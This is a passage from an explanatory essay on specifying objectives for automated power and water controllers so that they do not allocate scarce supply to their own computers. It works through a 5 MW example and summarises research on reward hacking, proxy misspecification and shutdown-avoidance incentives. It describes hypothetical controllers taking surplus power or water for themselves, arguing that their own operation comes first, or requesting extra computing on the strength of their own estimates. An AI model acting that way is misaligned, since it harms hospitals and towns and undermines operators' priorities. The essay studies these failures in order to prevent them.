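# Specifying objectives for autonomous controllers of critical infrastructure so that they do not favour their own operation

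## How automated controllers share out scarce power and water

Electricity and water networks supply many users from a shared source, and software called the *controller* helps to decide how much each user receives. Anything that draws on the shared resource is a *load*. A *critical load*, such as a hospital or the pumps that keep a town's taps running, is one whose loss endangers life or other essential services. Normally there is enough for everybody, and the controller mostly keeps costs down and equipment within its limits. After a storm or the failure of a power station, there may not be enough. *Load shedding* is the practice of deliberately cutting supply to some users so that the rest of the system keeps working. On a power grid this decision has to be made quickly, because generation and consumption must balance from one second to the next. If consumption runs too far ahead, generators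 disconnect to protect themselves and a shortage can turn into a blackout.

The controller's *own load* is what its computers, cooling and communications draw from the resource it manages. *Self-serving allocation* means that the controller supplies itself beyond what the intended priorities allow while loads that rank above it go short. This could happen if engineers write the controller's goals badly, and how it would happen depends on how the controller decides allocations.

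### The control loop

A controller repeats four steps, every few seconds for some tasks and every few minutes for others. It first collects sensor readings of voltages, power flows and switch positions on a grid, or of tank levels, pressures and pump speeds on a water network.

Some readings are late, missing or contradictory, so the next step is to estimate the system's state. Software fits the readings to a physical model of the network and works out the most likely condition of the whole system, including places without sensors.

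The controller then chooses an allocation. Its *objective* is the quantity that engineers build, train or instruct it to maximise. A *constraint* is a condition that an allocation must meet, such as that no line carries more current than it can bear. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the controller takes in each state of the network.

In the last step, the controller acts by opening a breaker, turning up a generator or closing a valve. In many control rooms, a human operator can block the action before it happens. The next round of measurements captures the effect, and the loop starts again. Water shortfalls are less urgent than electricity shortfalls because a full tank can cover them for hours, but the pumps need power, so a power shortage soon causes a water shortage.

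### A damaged network with 5 MW

In a hypothetical case, a storm has damaged a network and left it with 5 megawatts (MW) of supply for four loads with a total demand of 14 MW. The objective awards points for each megawatt-hour (MWh, one megawatt for one hour) that a load receives.

| Load | Demand (MW) | Points per MWh | Intended share (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Water pumps | 2 | 8 | 0.9 |
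| Homes | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Controller's computing site | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 14 | | 5 |

Of the 2 MW that the computing site can use, only 0.1 MW runs the control function. This is the *essential own load*, the part without which control stops. The other 1.9 MW is *surplus own load*, which might be other computing jobs in the same building. The intended split keeps the control function alive, supplies the hospital in full and gives the pumps whatever remains. The homes go dark. (Real switches tend to cut off whole streets at once; the example lets every load take any fraction of its demand, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

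### Controllers that solve an optimisation problem

The mathematical optimiser is the oldest of the three kinds of controller in use or under study. Engineers write the objective and the constraints as equations, and a program called a solver searches for the allocation with the highest score. If h, p, r and c are the megawatts that go to the hospital, the pumps, the homes and the computing site, the problem is to maximise 10h + 8p + 1r + 0c, subject to h + p + r + c ≤ 5 and the constraint that no load receives more than it demands.

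The solver supplies the hospital first, because a megawatt-hour there scores the most points, and gives the last megawatt to the pumps. This split scores 48 points an hour but leaves the computing site without power, so the controller would shut itself down. The intended split scores 47.2. To get it, engineers have to add another constraint, c ≥ 0.1, which keeps the controller on but lowers the score by 0.8 points an hour. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the *fallback*, the human operators or simpler controls that take over when the controller stops. As it stands, the example's objective is biased against the controller, but small changes can make it favour the controller instead.

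Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that grid operating and planning studies already rely on optimisers. A common use is economic dispatch, which finds the cheapest way for the available generators to meet demand. Optimisers work less well when the number of possible choices is very large, as in topology control, where an operator relieves an overloaded line by changing how equipment connects inside a substation. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count 55 possible switching actions at a substation with seven connected elements, and over 65,000 configurations at some larger ones.

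For that reason Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, consider real-time topology optimisation impractical for system operators. They propose computing a short list of good layouts in advance for operators to choose from, and they tested this on a standard 118-node model grid. TenneT, a transmission operator in the Netherlands and Germany, has built a day-ahead planning tool named GridOptions, according to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026). The experiments in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) are slightly closer to live operation because they use operational data from two European grids, but each run covers a single moment of a past day, and the same method gave vastly different results at other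 moments. All of this work concerns how to route power around a bottleneck, and none of it involves choosing whether a hospital or a pump gets power.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error instead of following a solution method that someone wrote down. It tries actions in a simulator and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. One run of the simulator from start to finish is an *episode*. Over many episodes, the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting policy is fast because engineers can run it without any further search. The objective is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less.

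RL2Grid, the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, shows what this looks like for a grid. The team included staff of the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, and built on RTE's own simulator. An episode is a month of operation in five-minute steps, so the policy faces more than 8,000 decisions. It can either switch connections or change what the generators produce. The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

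R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

The first term adds a fixed reward for every step in which the grid stays up. The second rises with the spare capacity on the lines and falls when lines overload or disconnect. The third subtracts the cost of changing the generators' schedule and of energy lost in transmission. "Survive" refers to the grid, and nothing in the formula rewards keeping the policy's own computers running.

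The team then trained several standard algorithms and measured the share of the month for which each kept the grid running. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, an algorithm called PPO scored 0.74. Its score rose to 0.99 when the team added a rule from operators' practice, which was to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no combination of algorithm and rule scored above 0.29 at the easiest level, which had 50 switching actions to choose from. These scores are poor, but they come from off-the-shelf methods limited to 48 hours of computing time, so they are a baseline that a specialist team could well beat.

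Marchesini and colleagues also tried to forbid load shedding. Their constraint adds 1 to a count at every step in which total generation falls short of total demand, plus 1 if part of the grid becomes an electrical island, and sets the limit for the count at zero. The training method enforces this limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The constrained policy did badly even on the smallest grid and still broke its limits often. A second constraint covered line overloads, but these were more severe than under policies with no constraint. The researchers guess that the penalties made the problem too hard to learn.

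A more basic difficulty is that RL2Grid trains policies to prevent shortages, not to share out power when a network is already short of it. An episode ends as soon as demand goes unmet, so the damaged network with its 5 MW would fail at the first step whatever the policy did. The load-shedding formula also compares only two totals, so a megawatt cut from a hospital counts the same as a megawatt cut from houses. Training a policy to share out scarce power would require a reward like the points in the table above, with the same room for error in writing it.

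Nearly all of this remains research. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among the tasks that researchers have tried. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that the use of RL controllers in real power systems "remains limited". It attributes this to standard methods maximising average reward, with no guarantee against a catastrophic action in a rare situation, and to policies often failing on grids they were not trained on. Its remedy is a *safety filter*, a separate mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect. Marchesini and colleagues note that their data are realistic but synthetic, that real grids can have thousands of nodes, and that random simulated failures cannot establish that a system will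 withstand the loss of any single component, which operators must know.

### Language-model agents that call engineering tools

The newest kind of controller is built around a large language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The model works as an *agent*, which means that it takes a request, selects a tool to call, such as a program that computes power flows, and uses the output to select its next step. Its objective comes partly from plain-language instructions and partly from what it learned in training, so it is harder to identify precisely than an objective written as an equation or a reward.

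Language models are unreliable at the physics of power networks. Rojas and colleagues warn that a model can write a fluent dispatch report for a schedule that violates the network's limits, with the same confidence as it would for a valid schedule. Their tutorial therefore has the model plan and explain, a trusted solver do the computing, and a verification step check the result against physical and operational limits before any number reaches the operator. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no answer.

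They compared this arrangement with a bare language model on four tasks. The task closest to rationing was scheduling the charging of many electric cars. The agent with a solver matched the best possible schedule, while the model on its own left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. On a harder task, repairing a simulated grid after equipment had failed, the agent with tools fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. The verification step can confirm only that an allocation is physically possible, so it would not stop a controller from giving its own computing site 2 MW while the pumps stand idle.

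Utilities use agents of this kind in planning. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes how engineers at Duke Energy, a large American utility, use agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the studies that precede a new connection to the grid. AWS says that preparing the data now takes hours instead of about two weeks. Conventional simulation software still does the calculations, and the engineers make the final decisions.

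### What software decides alone in 2026

Automatic load shedding is old. Relays on many grids disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency drops too low, following a list that engineers drew up beforehand. A controller that weighs the loads against each other during an emergency would be new, and the documented uses of AI in control rooms do not go that far.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as support for its operators' decisions. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, several of them on grid operations. One, led by Siemens Energy, will rank switching options for an operator to review. POWER magazine noted that nearly all the awards pay for a first phase that tests whether an approach works. According to AZoM, a science news site, the Pacific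 Northwest National Laboratory is using a test control centre to try out AWS tools for severe weather and attacks on the grid.

The evidence on water is less complete. Emerson (2026), a maker of industrial control systems, announced five AI agents that diagnose faults, sort alarms and recommend actions in power and water plants, while operators "always retain command". This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it is more about running plants than sharing water among towns.

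RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes autonomous systems already in use that adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, and others that move customers' consumption to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling systems more than doubled the energy in reserve and cut average costs by around 10%. RAND also warns that an AI system might take energy away from old, poorly insulated homes if doing so improved the grid's performance. The harm in that case would come from an objective that leaves out something people care about, not from self-interest.

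Utilities are under pressure to hand more control to automated systems. A data centre's demand can jump within tens of milliseconds, and Todd Hay, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest laboratory, argues that humans cannot keep up without automated tools, though he still wants a person to make the decision. This shift is slowed because utilities struggle to account for the AI they already use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

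Outsiders know even less. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that the state's utilities certainly use AI but that the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the review he wants would cover electricity, gas and water. New York's regulator voted in September to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, starting within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Until such reports are in, the claim that AI does not yet ration anybody's power or water rests largely on what companies have chosen to disclose.

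## What counts as self-serving allocation

The reports that New York's regulator has ordered from utilities could reveal self-serving allocation only if outsiders have a definition they can apply to a record of how much power each load received.

An allocation is self-serving if it gives the controller's own load more than the intended priorities allow, given what the controller had reason to believe about the network at the time, and if at least one load with a higher-priority claim to the extra supply receives less than it would have if the controller had kept to its share. The intended priorities are the order of claims that the people responsible for the network set before the emergency.

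On the storm-damaged network with 5 MW, the intended split gives the computing site 0.1 MW. If the site takes the full 2 MW it can use, 3 MW remain for everyone else, and even a perfect division of that remainder leaves the hospital a quarter short and the pumps with nothing. The extra 1.9 MW deprives the hospital of 1 MW and the pumps of 0.9 MW, so the allocation meets both conditions. Suppose instead that the storm has also cut the site off from all other loads, and that a small generator on the site's side of the break supplies it. Running at 2 MW still exceeds the site's share and may waste fuel, but it isn't self-serving, because the power could not have reached anybody else.

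The essential 0.1 MW of the controller's own load ranks ahead of the pumps. The surplus ranks below the homes, so it should get no power until supply passes 12.1 MW, which is enough for the hospital, the pumps, the homes and the control function together. In most cases, then, the excess is surplus load that the controller supplied before higher-ranked loads. The exception is when a controller keeps its essential load running after operators have ordered it to hand over to the fallback, because that load then counts as excess too.

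Neither condition requires a motive. If an engineer types 11 points for the computing site where the table should have 0, the solver will power the site before the hospital, even though a solver has no motives. Leaving motive out makes the definition usable, because logs record megawatts, while intentions inside a neural network are much harder to establish. However, the definition does not identify the cause. A typing error and a policy that has learned to protect its own power supply can produce the same log, and they need different repairs.

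Another limitation of the definition is that it takes the intended priorities as given. If a vendor wrote them and put its whole computing site at the top, a controller that supplies the site first is following those priorities, so its allocation does not count as self-serving. Any objection then has to be made to whoever approved the priorities.

### Legitimate self-supply

Some parts of a power system must receive electricity before customers can. After a total blackout, most power stations cannot start without electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Operators therefore begin with a *blackstart resource*, which Power Magazine describes as one or more generating units that can start without support from the grid. This resource supplies the next power station, which helps to start others, while many customers remain without power.

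*System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires each transmission operator to plan in advance how it will restart the grid and to get the plan approved. The standard became mandatory in British Columbia in October 2020. The plan must cover substation equipment, generating units waiting to start, the outside power that nuclear plants need, and load that operators reconnect only because generators need steady demand to hold their frequency. Some houses might therefore get power back early even though nobody judged them important.

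Supplying power for a restart differs from self-serving allocation mostly because the intended priorities already include it. They include it because using power for a restart makes more power available to everyone. The priority is also temporary. Under the standard, the restart phase ends once the choice of the next load no longer depends on the need to control frequency or voltage. Powering a controller's surplus computing does not increase the supply and has no natural end point.

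A similar argument supports protecting the power supply of control centres. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* requires grid operators to have a plan for continuing their work if the main centre fails, and the plan must include power sources for the backup. When a network's operators reserve a battery or diesel generator for a control room, they are openly choosing to supply their own operation. The reserved source also reduces the power the control room must draw from the damaged network, possibly to zero.

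### Failures that resemble it

A forecasting error can misdirect power without any bias towards the controller. Suppose supply on the damaged network appears to have recovered to 14 MW, and the controller switches its whole computing site back on, as the priorities allow. A generator then fails, and the hospital is briefly short of power while the computing site runs at full power. The allocation becomes self-serving if the controller leaves the site on when the new readings arrive instead of correcting the error.

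Genuine forecasting errors can be large. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, 2021) found that ERCOT's seasonal forecast for an extreme winter peak was 14.3% below actual demand, counting the demand that operators had to cut. It attributed the error to a historical sample with many mild winters and few cold ones. Nothing suggests that the error favoured anybody's own load. A long run of errors that all favoured the controller would be more suspicious, because training could have rewarded the bias, but a single incident is not enough to distinguish a genuine error from a trained bias.

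A controller might also favour its owner's other property. If a utility owns a factory and the controller keeps the factory running while the pumps stand idle, the town is harmed as much as if the controller had powered its own computers instead. This is an old kind of conflict of interest, usually addressed by rules that separate the operators of a network from the owners of the loads on it. The controller's own load is hard to separate from other loads when the control software shares a building with other computing jobs. The 5 MW example counts the whole site as own load because everything there runs on the same computers and cooling. If a tenant had separate machines behind the same meter, their consumption would not be own load, but measuring it separately would require a second meter.

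The most common failure may be a controller that puts its assigned task above people's needs. RAND's warning about poorly insulated homes describes one example. Another is a controller that meets a target for low transmission losses by cutting off a remote village. Both could do serious harm while the controller's computers draw exactly their permitted share of power. This failure overlaps with self-serving allocation when a controller takes extra power for itself to carry out its task. The definition covers such cases because it does not depend on the reason for the excess.

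### The argument that the controller comes first

There is a respectable case for giving the controller whatever it needs before anybody else gets anything. In its strongest form it has three premises:

1. Every load on the network depends on the controller.
2. The controller stops if its own load loses power.
3. A load that others depend on should receive power before they do.

It follows that the controller's own load comes first, even before the hospital's. The events in Texas show why someone might believe this. FERC and NERC recount that in the early hours of 15 February 2021, generators were failing so fast that ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to keep roughly another 17,000 MW from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. If someone had switched off the control room to save a little power for a hospital, the hospital might well have lost all power a few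 minutes later.

But the dependence in premise 1 is on control, and the controller may not be the only source of control. The NERC standard on control centres requires the backup to be fully working within two hours and bars the main and backup centres from relying on each other for the functions they must provide. Operators must also test the arrangement every year for at least two continuous hours. Where such a fallback exists, the controller is worth only the difference between what it achieves and what the fallback would achieve.

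In the 5 MW example, the controller delivers 47.2 points an hour when it takes only its essential 0.1 MW. If the fallback uses no power from the network but divides the supply less well and achieves 40, the controller is worth its 0.1 MW. It would be worth up to 1 MW, because taking that much from the pumps lowers the score by 8 points, from 48 to 40. If the controller takes the full 2 MW, however, the remaining 3 MW go to the hospital and score 30, so the town would be better off without the controller. If the fallback could achieve more than 47.2, even the essential load would not be worth supplying.

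The fallback premise has weak points too. A two-hour changeover is far too long when operators have nine minutes, although automatic relays can cut load in the meantime and the standard requires a plan for managing the changeover. NERC does not require a second backup, so during an unplanned outage of either centre, the other may be the only one working, and the case for keeping it powered is then much stronger. The annual test lasts two hours, while the cuts in Texas lasted nearly three days. The rules are also for centres with human operators. People who have spent years watching an automated controller allocate power may do it poorly when they have to take over, and a test that only shows that the screens work would not reveal this.

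Premise 2 is true only of the control function, not of the site's other 1.9 MW. The argument uses "the controller" to mean both a function that the town needs and a building full of computers, but only the function is indispensable. Grid operators have long treated their own consumption as partly dispensable. NERC's *Emergency Operations Planning* (2005) listed reducing the system's own energy use to a minimum as an element of an emergency plan, and the newer emergency standard also includes cuts to utilities' internal energy use.

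How much power a real control function needs is an open question. The standard on control-centre backup sets no figure, and 0.1 MW is an invented number. A controller that solves equations on a few servers could need less. One that runs a large language model might need more, and if the model could not run at reduced power, a larger share of the total load would be essential. That would weaken the reply based on partial shutdown and make a low-power fallback more valuable.

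Premise 3 is too broad, because if being needed were enough to come first, most of the economy would come first. Power stations depend on gas, gas compressors depend on electricity, and both depend on staff who need heated homes and open roads. The premise also gives no way to rank two systems that need each other. NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness* (2023), a drafting team's non-binding explanation of a draft standard, takes a more practical position. It says that critical loads should not all have the same priority, and that how critical a load is depends on the depth, length and season of the shortage. If conditions keep getting worse, operators may have to cut some critical loads to save the system.

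The controller's essential load can deserve power ahead of a hospital, but only as long as no fallback can do the controller's job nearly as well. The argument does not justify the same priority for the surplus load, which in the example is 95% of what the site can draw.

### The gas supply in Texas

The Texas storm is also the best real example of a supply chain whose own needs should have had priority but didn't. At the worst point, ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died in the storm across the region, most from causes connected with the outages.

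The utilities' load-shedding plans were meant to spare critical loads, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed had no critical status or other protection from the cuts that operators ordered. When utilities cut power to an area, they could therefore stop equipment that supplied gas to power stations, leaving the stations with less fuel. ERCOT, which orders load shedding but does not carry it out, had not foreseen this feedback loop.

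The loop seems to have had a real but secondary effect. The investigators concluded that load shedding "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production, but they could not determine how much. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the fall (21.5% elsewhere in the same document), but this includes losses from power lines that the weather brought down. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 58%. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60% had already failed or lost output before operators shed any load. In gas processing, the share of losses due to power cuts rose from 15% before load shedding to 21% on the worst day, which suggests that load shedding had some effect.

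A gas compressor that keeps a power station running may need to get electricity before houses, and sometimes before another critical load. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. FERC approved the revised emergency standard in February 2024, according to Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5* called protection for gas facilities that serve power stations "essential" to reliable operation. The NERC drafting team had rejected blanket protection for critical gas loads as unreasonable, and suggested giving compressors on pipelines to power stations priority over gas wells. These positions are compatible if someone identifies which facilities the power stations need.

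Under the definition, a controller that had supplied a gas compressor ahead of its assigned place would have broken the intended priorities, perhaps to everyone's benefit, but the allocation would not have been self-serving, because the compressor is not part of the controller's own load. In Texas the priorities themselves were wrong, and the state responded by changing them. A law of June 2021 provides for giving gas facilities critical status, but only if they are prepared to operate in a weather emergency. A similar condition would suit controllers, because power is wasted on a computing site whose extra work improves nothing, just as it is on a gas facility that freezes anyway.

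### A controller cooled by its own reservoir

A controller might manage a town's reservoir and use water from it to cool its own computers. Cooling is part of the controller's own load, so this water counts as an allocation to itself, but how much of it counts is less obvious. If the system draws 200 cubic metres a day and returns 150 as warm water, the town loses 50 cubic metres a day, or all 200 if the returned water is too warm to use.

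The harder problem is water that the controller holds back for itself but never draws. Suppose its cooling intake works only while the reservoir is at least 12 metres deep, and the town's intake works down to 9 metres. In a drought, the controller stops supplying the town when the level falls to 12 metres. The computers still use only 50 cubic metres a day, a trivial amount, but the town has lost access to all the water between the two levels.

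A controller's allocation includes anything it holds back for its own use, as well as what it consumes. Suppose a reservoir controller stops supplying a town when the water falls to 12 metres, because its own intake fails below that level, although the town could use another 3 metres. The water held back counts towards the controller's allocation, as does charge kept in a battery for a computing site. Whether holding it back is self-serving can be checked without guessing at motives. If the town's intake also failed below 12 metres, stopping there would protect the town, and the allocation would not be self-serving. The case for giving the controller special treatment is also weaker here than on a power grid, because a town with full tanks can wait out a two-hour handover to human operators, who could then use the remaining 3 metres of water.

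### Extra computing for better forecasts

A controller built on a language model might respond to the 5 MW shortage by requesting more power for its own site, on the grounds that extra computing would improve its forecasts and get more electricity to the hospital later. This could be true, since better forecasts help operators decide what to switch on and when.

The request is still for surplus own load, because control continues without it. Whether the priorities should allow it depends on how much the better forecast saves. An extra 0.5 MW for an hour takes 0.5 MWh from the pumps, worth 4 points. To break even, the better forecast has to save the pumps 0.5 MWh that they would otherwise have lost, or save the hospital 0.4 MWh. The controller's own estimate of that saving is poor evidence, because that estimate also determines how much power its site gets. Engineers could test the claim on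 a calm day by running the forecasts for past storms with and without the extra computing.

Computing might not have been the bottleneck. The ERCOT forecast was too low because it was based on mild winters, and FERC and NERC proposed building extreme scenarios from cold ones. More computing on the same data would probably have produced a more precise forecast that was still wrong. Where extra computing does help, it can often run in a building outside the damaged area without affecting the pumps. If neither a test nor an outside site is available during the emergency, the controller should have to do without the extra computing. Taking the power anyway would be self-serving allocation, even if the forecast turned out to be sound, unless the people responsible for the network had agreed to it beforehand or the pumps were unaffected.

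## How a written objective can favour the controller directly

A controller that takes extra power to improve its forecasts is planning ahead, but much simpler errors can produce the same allocation without any planning. For example, an engineer may write an objective that accidentally rewards supplying the controller's own load, and the solver or trained policy then maximises it as written.

### One critical label for a whole building

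Suppose the utility's list of critical loads has one entry per electricity meter. The control function on the storm-damaged network needs protection, so somebody marks the computing site as critical and gives it 12 points per MWh, above the hospital's 10. The label is reasonable for the 0.1 MW that runs the control function and wrong for the other 1.9 MW, but the objective gives both the same weight.

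With the site ranked first, the solver gives it 2 MW, which leaves 3 MW for the hospital and none for the pumps. The solver is working correctly, because this allocation scores 54 points an hour under the mistaken objective and the intended split scores only 48.4. Under the original point values, the town loses 17.2 points an hour: 10 for the 1 MW taken from the hospital and 7.2 for the 0.9 MW taken from the pumps.

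The exact number matters only when it changes the order of the loads. The table shows the result for several labels when the solver must always give the site at least 0.1 MW.

| Points per MWh for the site | Site (MW) | Hospital (MW) | Pumps (MW) | Homes (MW) | Score under the original points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 47.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
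| 12 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With 8 MW of supply, a label of 5 points would give the site its full 2 MW and leave the homes with nothing, when they should have had 1.9 MW. With 14 MW, none of these labels changes the allocation. The error in the objective could therefore have no visible effect for years, and a test at a single depth of shortage could miss it. A separate entry for the first 0.1 MW fixes the error, although its rank still has to be decided.

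With a solver, engineers can trace the bad allocation to the number that caused it. A trained policy is harder to diagnose. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise in reinforcement learning, shows this in a small simulated world with pits. When the reward for ending in a pit was 20, heading for the nearest pit was the best policy, and training found it in all ten runs. When the reward was 5, the trained program also headed for a pit, but training had failed to find a better policy. This second case was at first mistaken for *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a badly written reward. Calculating the true optimum distinguished the two cases. That calculation is easy for four loads, but engineers often turn to reinforcement learning because the network is too large for it.

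### Uptime as a target

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Uptime, the share of time a system is running and responding, is a tempting proxy to use for a controller because it is easy to measure and a controller that is not running is useless.

Suppose the objective adds a bonus for every hour the computing site is up. If the monitoring software counts the site as up only when every server in the building responds, the site needs 2 MW to earn the bonus. The town then loses the same 17.2 points an hour, so any larger bonus makes the solver cut off the pumps and part of the hospital. If "up" means only that the control function responds, 0.1 MW is enough, and even a bonus of 1,000 points would not make the solver send the site more power.

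Researchers have built test cases in which a proxy diverges from the real goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a simulated highway on-ramp, where the proxy is the vehicles' average speed and the real goal is a short average commute. Another test case is a toy garden with a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered when they are dry. A control room would have much the same problem if its screens all showed green while the pumps were idle.

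Uptime is also a means rather than an end, since people want the controller to run so that the hospital has power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the results can be when a reward function confuses the two. Its example has three states. In the common state the agent earns nothing, and if it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the goal, where it earns M points and returns to the common state.

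With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.19 points per step on average. A designer who wants to encourage progress might mistakenly give 1 point for the intermediate state instead of deducting 1. Under this mistaken reward, an agent that stays there for ever earns 1 point per step, while one that keeps going round earns about 0.21. The best policy is therefore to stay, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect when M is large enough and ε small enough.

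The theorem covers only the three-state example, but the paper names two properties that make other environments vulnerable. The most rewarding states must be hard to revisit, and some promising but unrewarding states must be easy to stay in. A damaged network has the second property, because a controller can run well while most of its customers have no supply. It mostly lacks the first, because full supply can last for months once crews have repaired the network. An objective that rewards supply throughout that time gives the controller a good reason to finish restoring supply. An objective that rewards each reconnection would be riskier, because the controller can earn that reward again only after another outage.

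An uptime bonus rewards a controller for staying on, whether or not this helps it do its task. This is a cruder fault than the incentive to avoid shutdown that can arise when a controller needs to be running to do its task.

### Loads missing from the objective

An objective can also favour the controller by leaving other users out. Suppose a separate company runs the water pumps, and the power utility's engineers forget to include the pumps in the objective. The engineers also leave out homes, because homes get nothing in a severe shortage anyway. The objective now awards 10 points per MWh for the hospital and 0.1 for the computing site, because the site's other jobs earn a little money.

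The solver gives the hospital 4 MW and the site the remaining 1 MW. The pumps lose the 0.9 MW they should have had, although the site's weight is only a hundredth of the hospital's. Any positive weight for the site would have had the same result, because the objective gives no score for powering the pumps. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of language models that reason while a user is still speaking, observes that in training, an objective narrower than the real task similarly "trades away behaviors it does not price".

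Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each one. On a power network, the attributes could be the supplies to the different loads. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, where s is the list of attribute values. C also rises with each attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine maximises a fixed proxy that rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and ignores the rest.

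Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and raise the score, so the optimisation would not have settled. This is why the pumps lose their last 0.9 MW.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which a low value for an ignored attribute is disastrous. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with U of at least u is compact.) The second is that at least one ignored attribute has a low enough minimum value. Full optimisation then drives people's utility down to u or below, and a lower minimum allows a worse outcome. This happens whichever J attributes the designer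 picks and whatever algorithm the machine uses. In the paper's example of a system that recommends online content, people care about four attributes, the proxy covers two, and utility eventually turns negative whichever two are chosen.

A power network in a shortage meets some of these conditions. The resource limit holds exactly, since the four loads on the damaged network can draw at most 5 MW in total. A solver also optimises fully, although a trained policy may not. But the hospital cannot use more than 4 MW or the site more than 2 MW, whereas in the model more is always better. These caps limit the damage, because taking power from an ignored load gains nothing once every load in the objective has all the power it can use. Supply cannot fall below zero, so the loss is finite, though leaving a town without water is probably bad enough for the theorem to matter.

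The model also does not quite cover the label error. All its attributes are things that people value, and its objectives fail by leaving some of them out. The 12-point label instead rewards computing that has no value under the town's priorities. If somebody values the site's other jobs even a little, the site counts as an attribute and the theorem can apply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave every ignored attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably written proxy is a gain for people. They concede that this is hard for a large and unknown set of attributes. A power shortage also makes it impractical. When supply falls from 14 MW to 5 MW, the controller does not have enough power to keep every ignored load at its old level. Engineers would need another baseline, such as what each load would receive under the fallback.

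The second remedy is for people to update the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine may waste resources, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only to raise the proxy's value. The designer then includes the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility people gain per unit of scarce resource. In the 5 MW example, sensitivity is the points per MWh, so a proxy limited to two loads would include the hospital and the pumps, and the site's surplus would get nothing.

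The guarantee holds only near the starting state, so people must revise the proxy before the machine has moved far from that state. This could work for a reservoir that falls over weeks. It would not have worked in Texas in February 2021, when operators had nine minutes to prevent a grid collapse. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state in theory, but engineers must then satisfy the assumptions of both.

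### How much an objective must specify

Writing a more detailed objective may not be a practical way to fix these errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concludes that the amount of detail needed can be impossibly large for a sufficiently capable agent.

Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V, which lies between two reference points. The upper one is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or about what people want. The lower one, v, is roughly what people could expect if a very capable agent maximised an objective that had nothing to do with their wishes. (More exactly, v is the average result of the best such objective plus half its standard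 deviation.) If the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, an objective that avoids catastrophe must carry at least this many bits of information about people's wishes:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. When p is small, the objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out unreachable.

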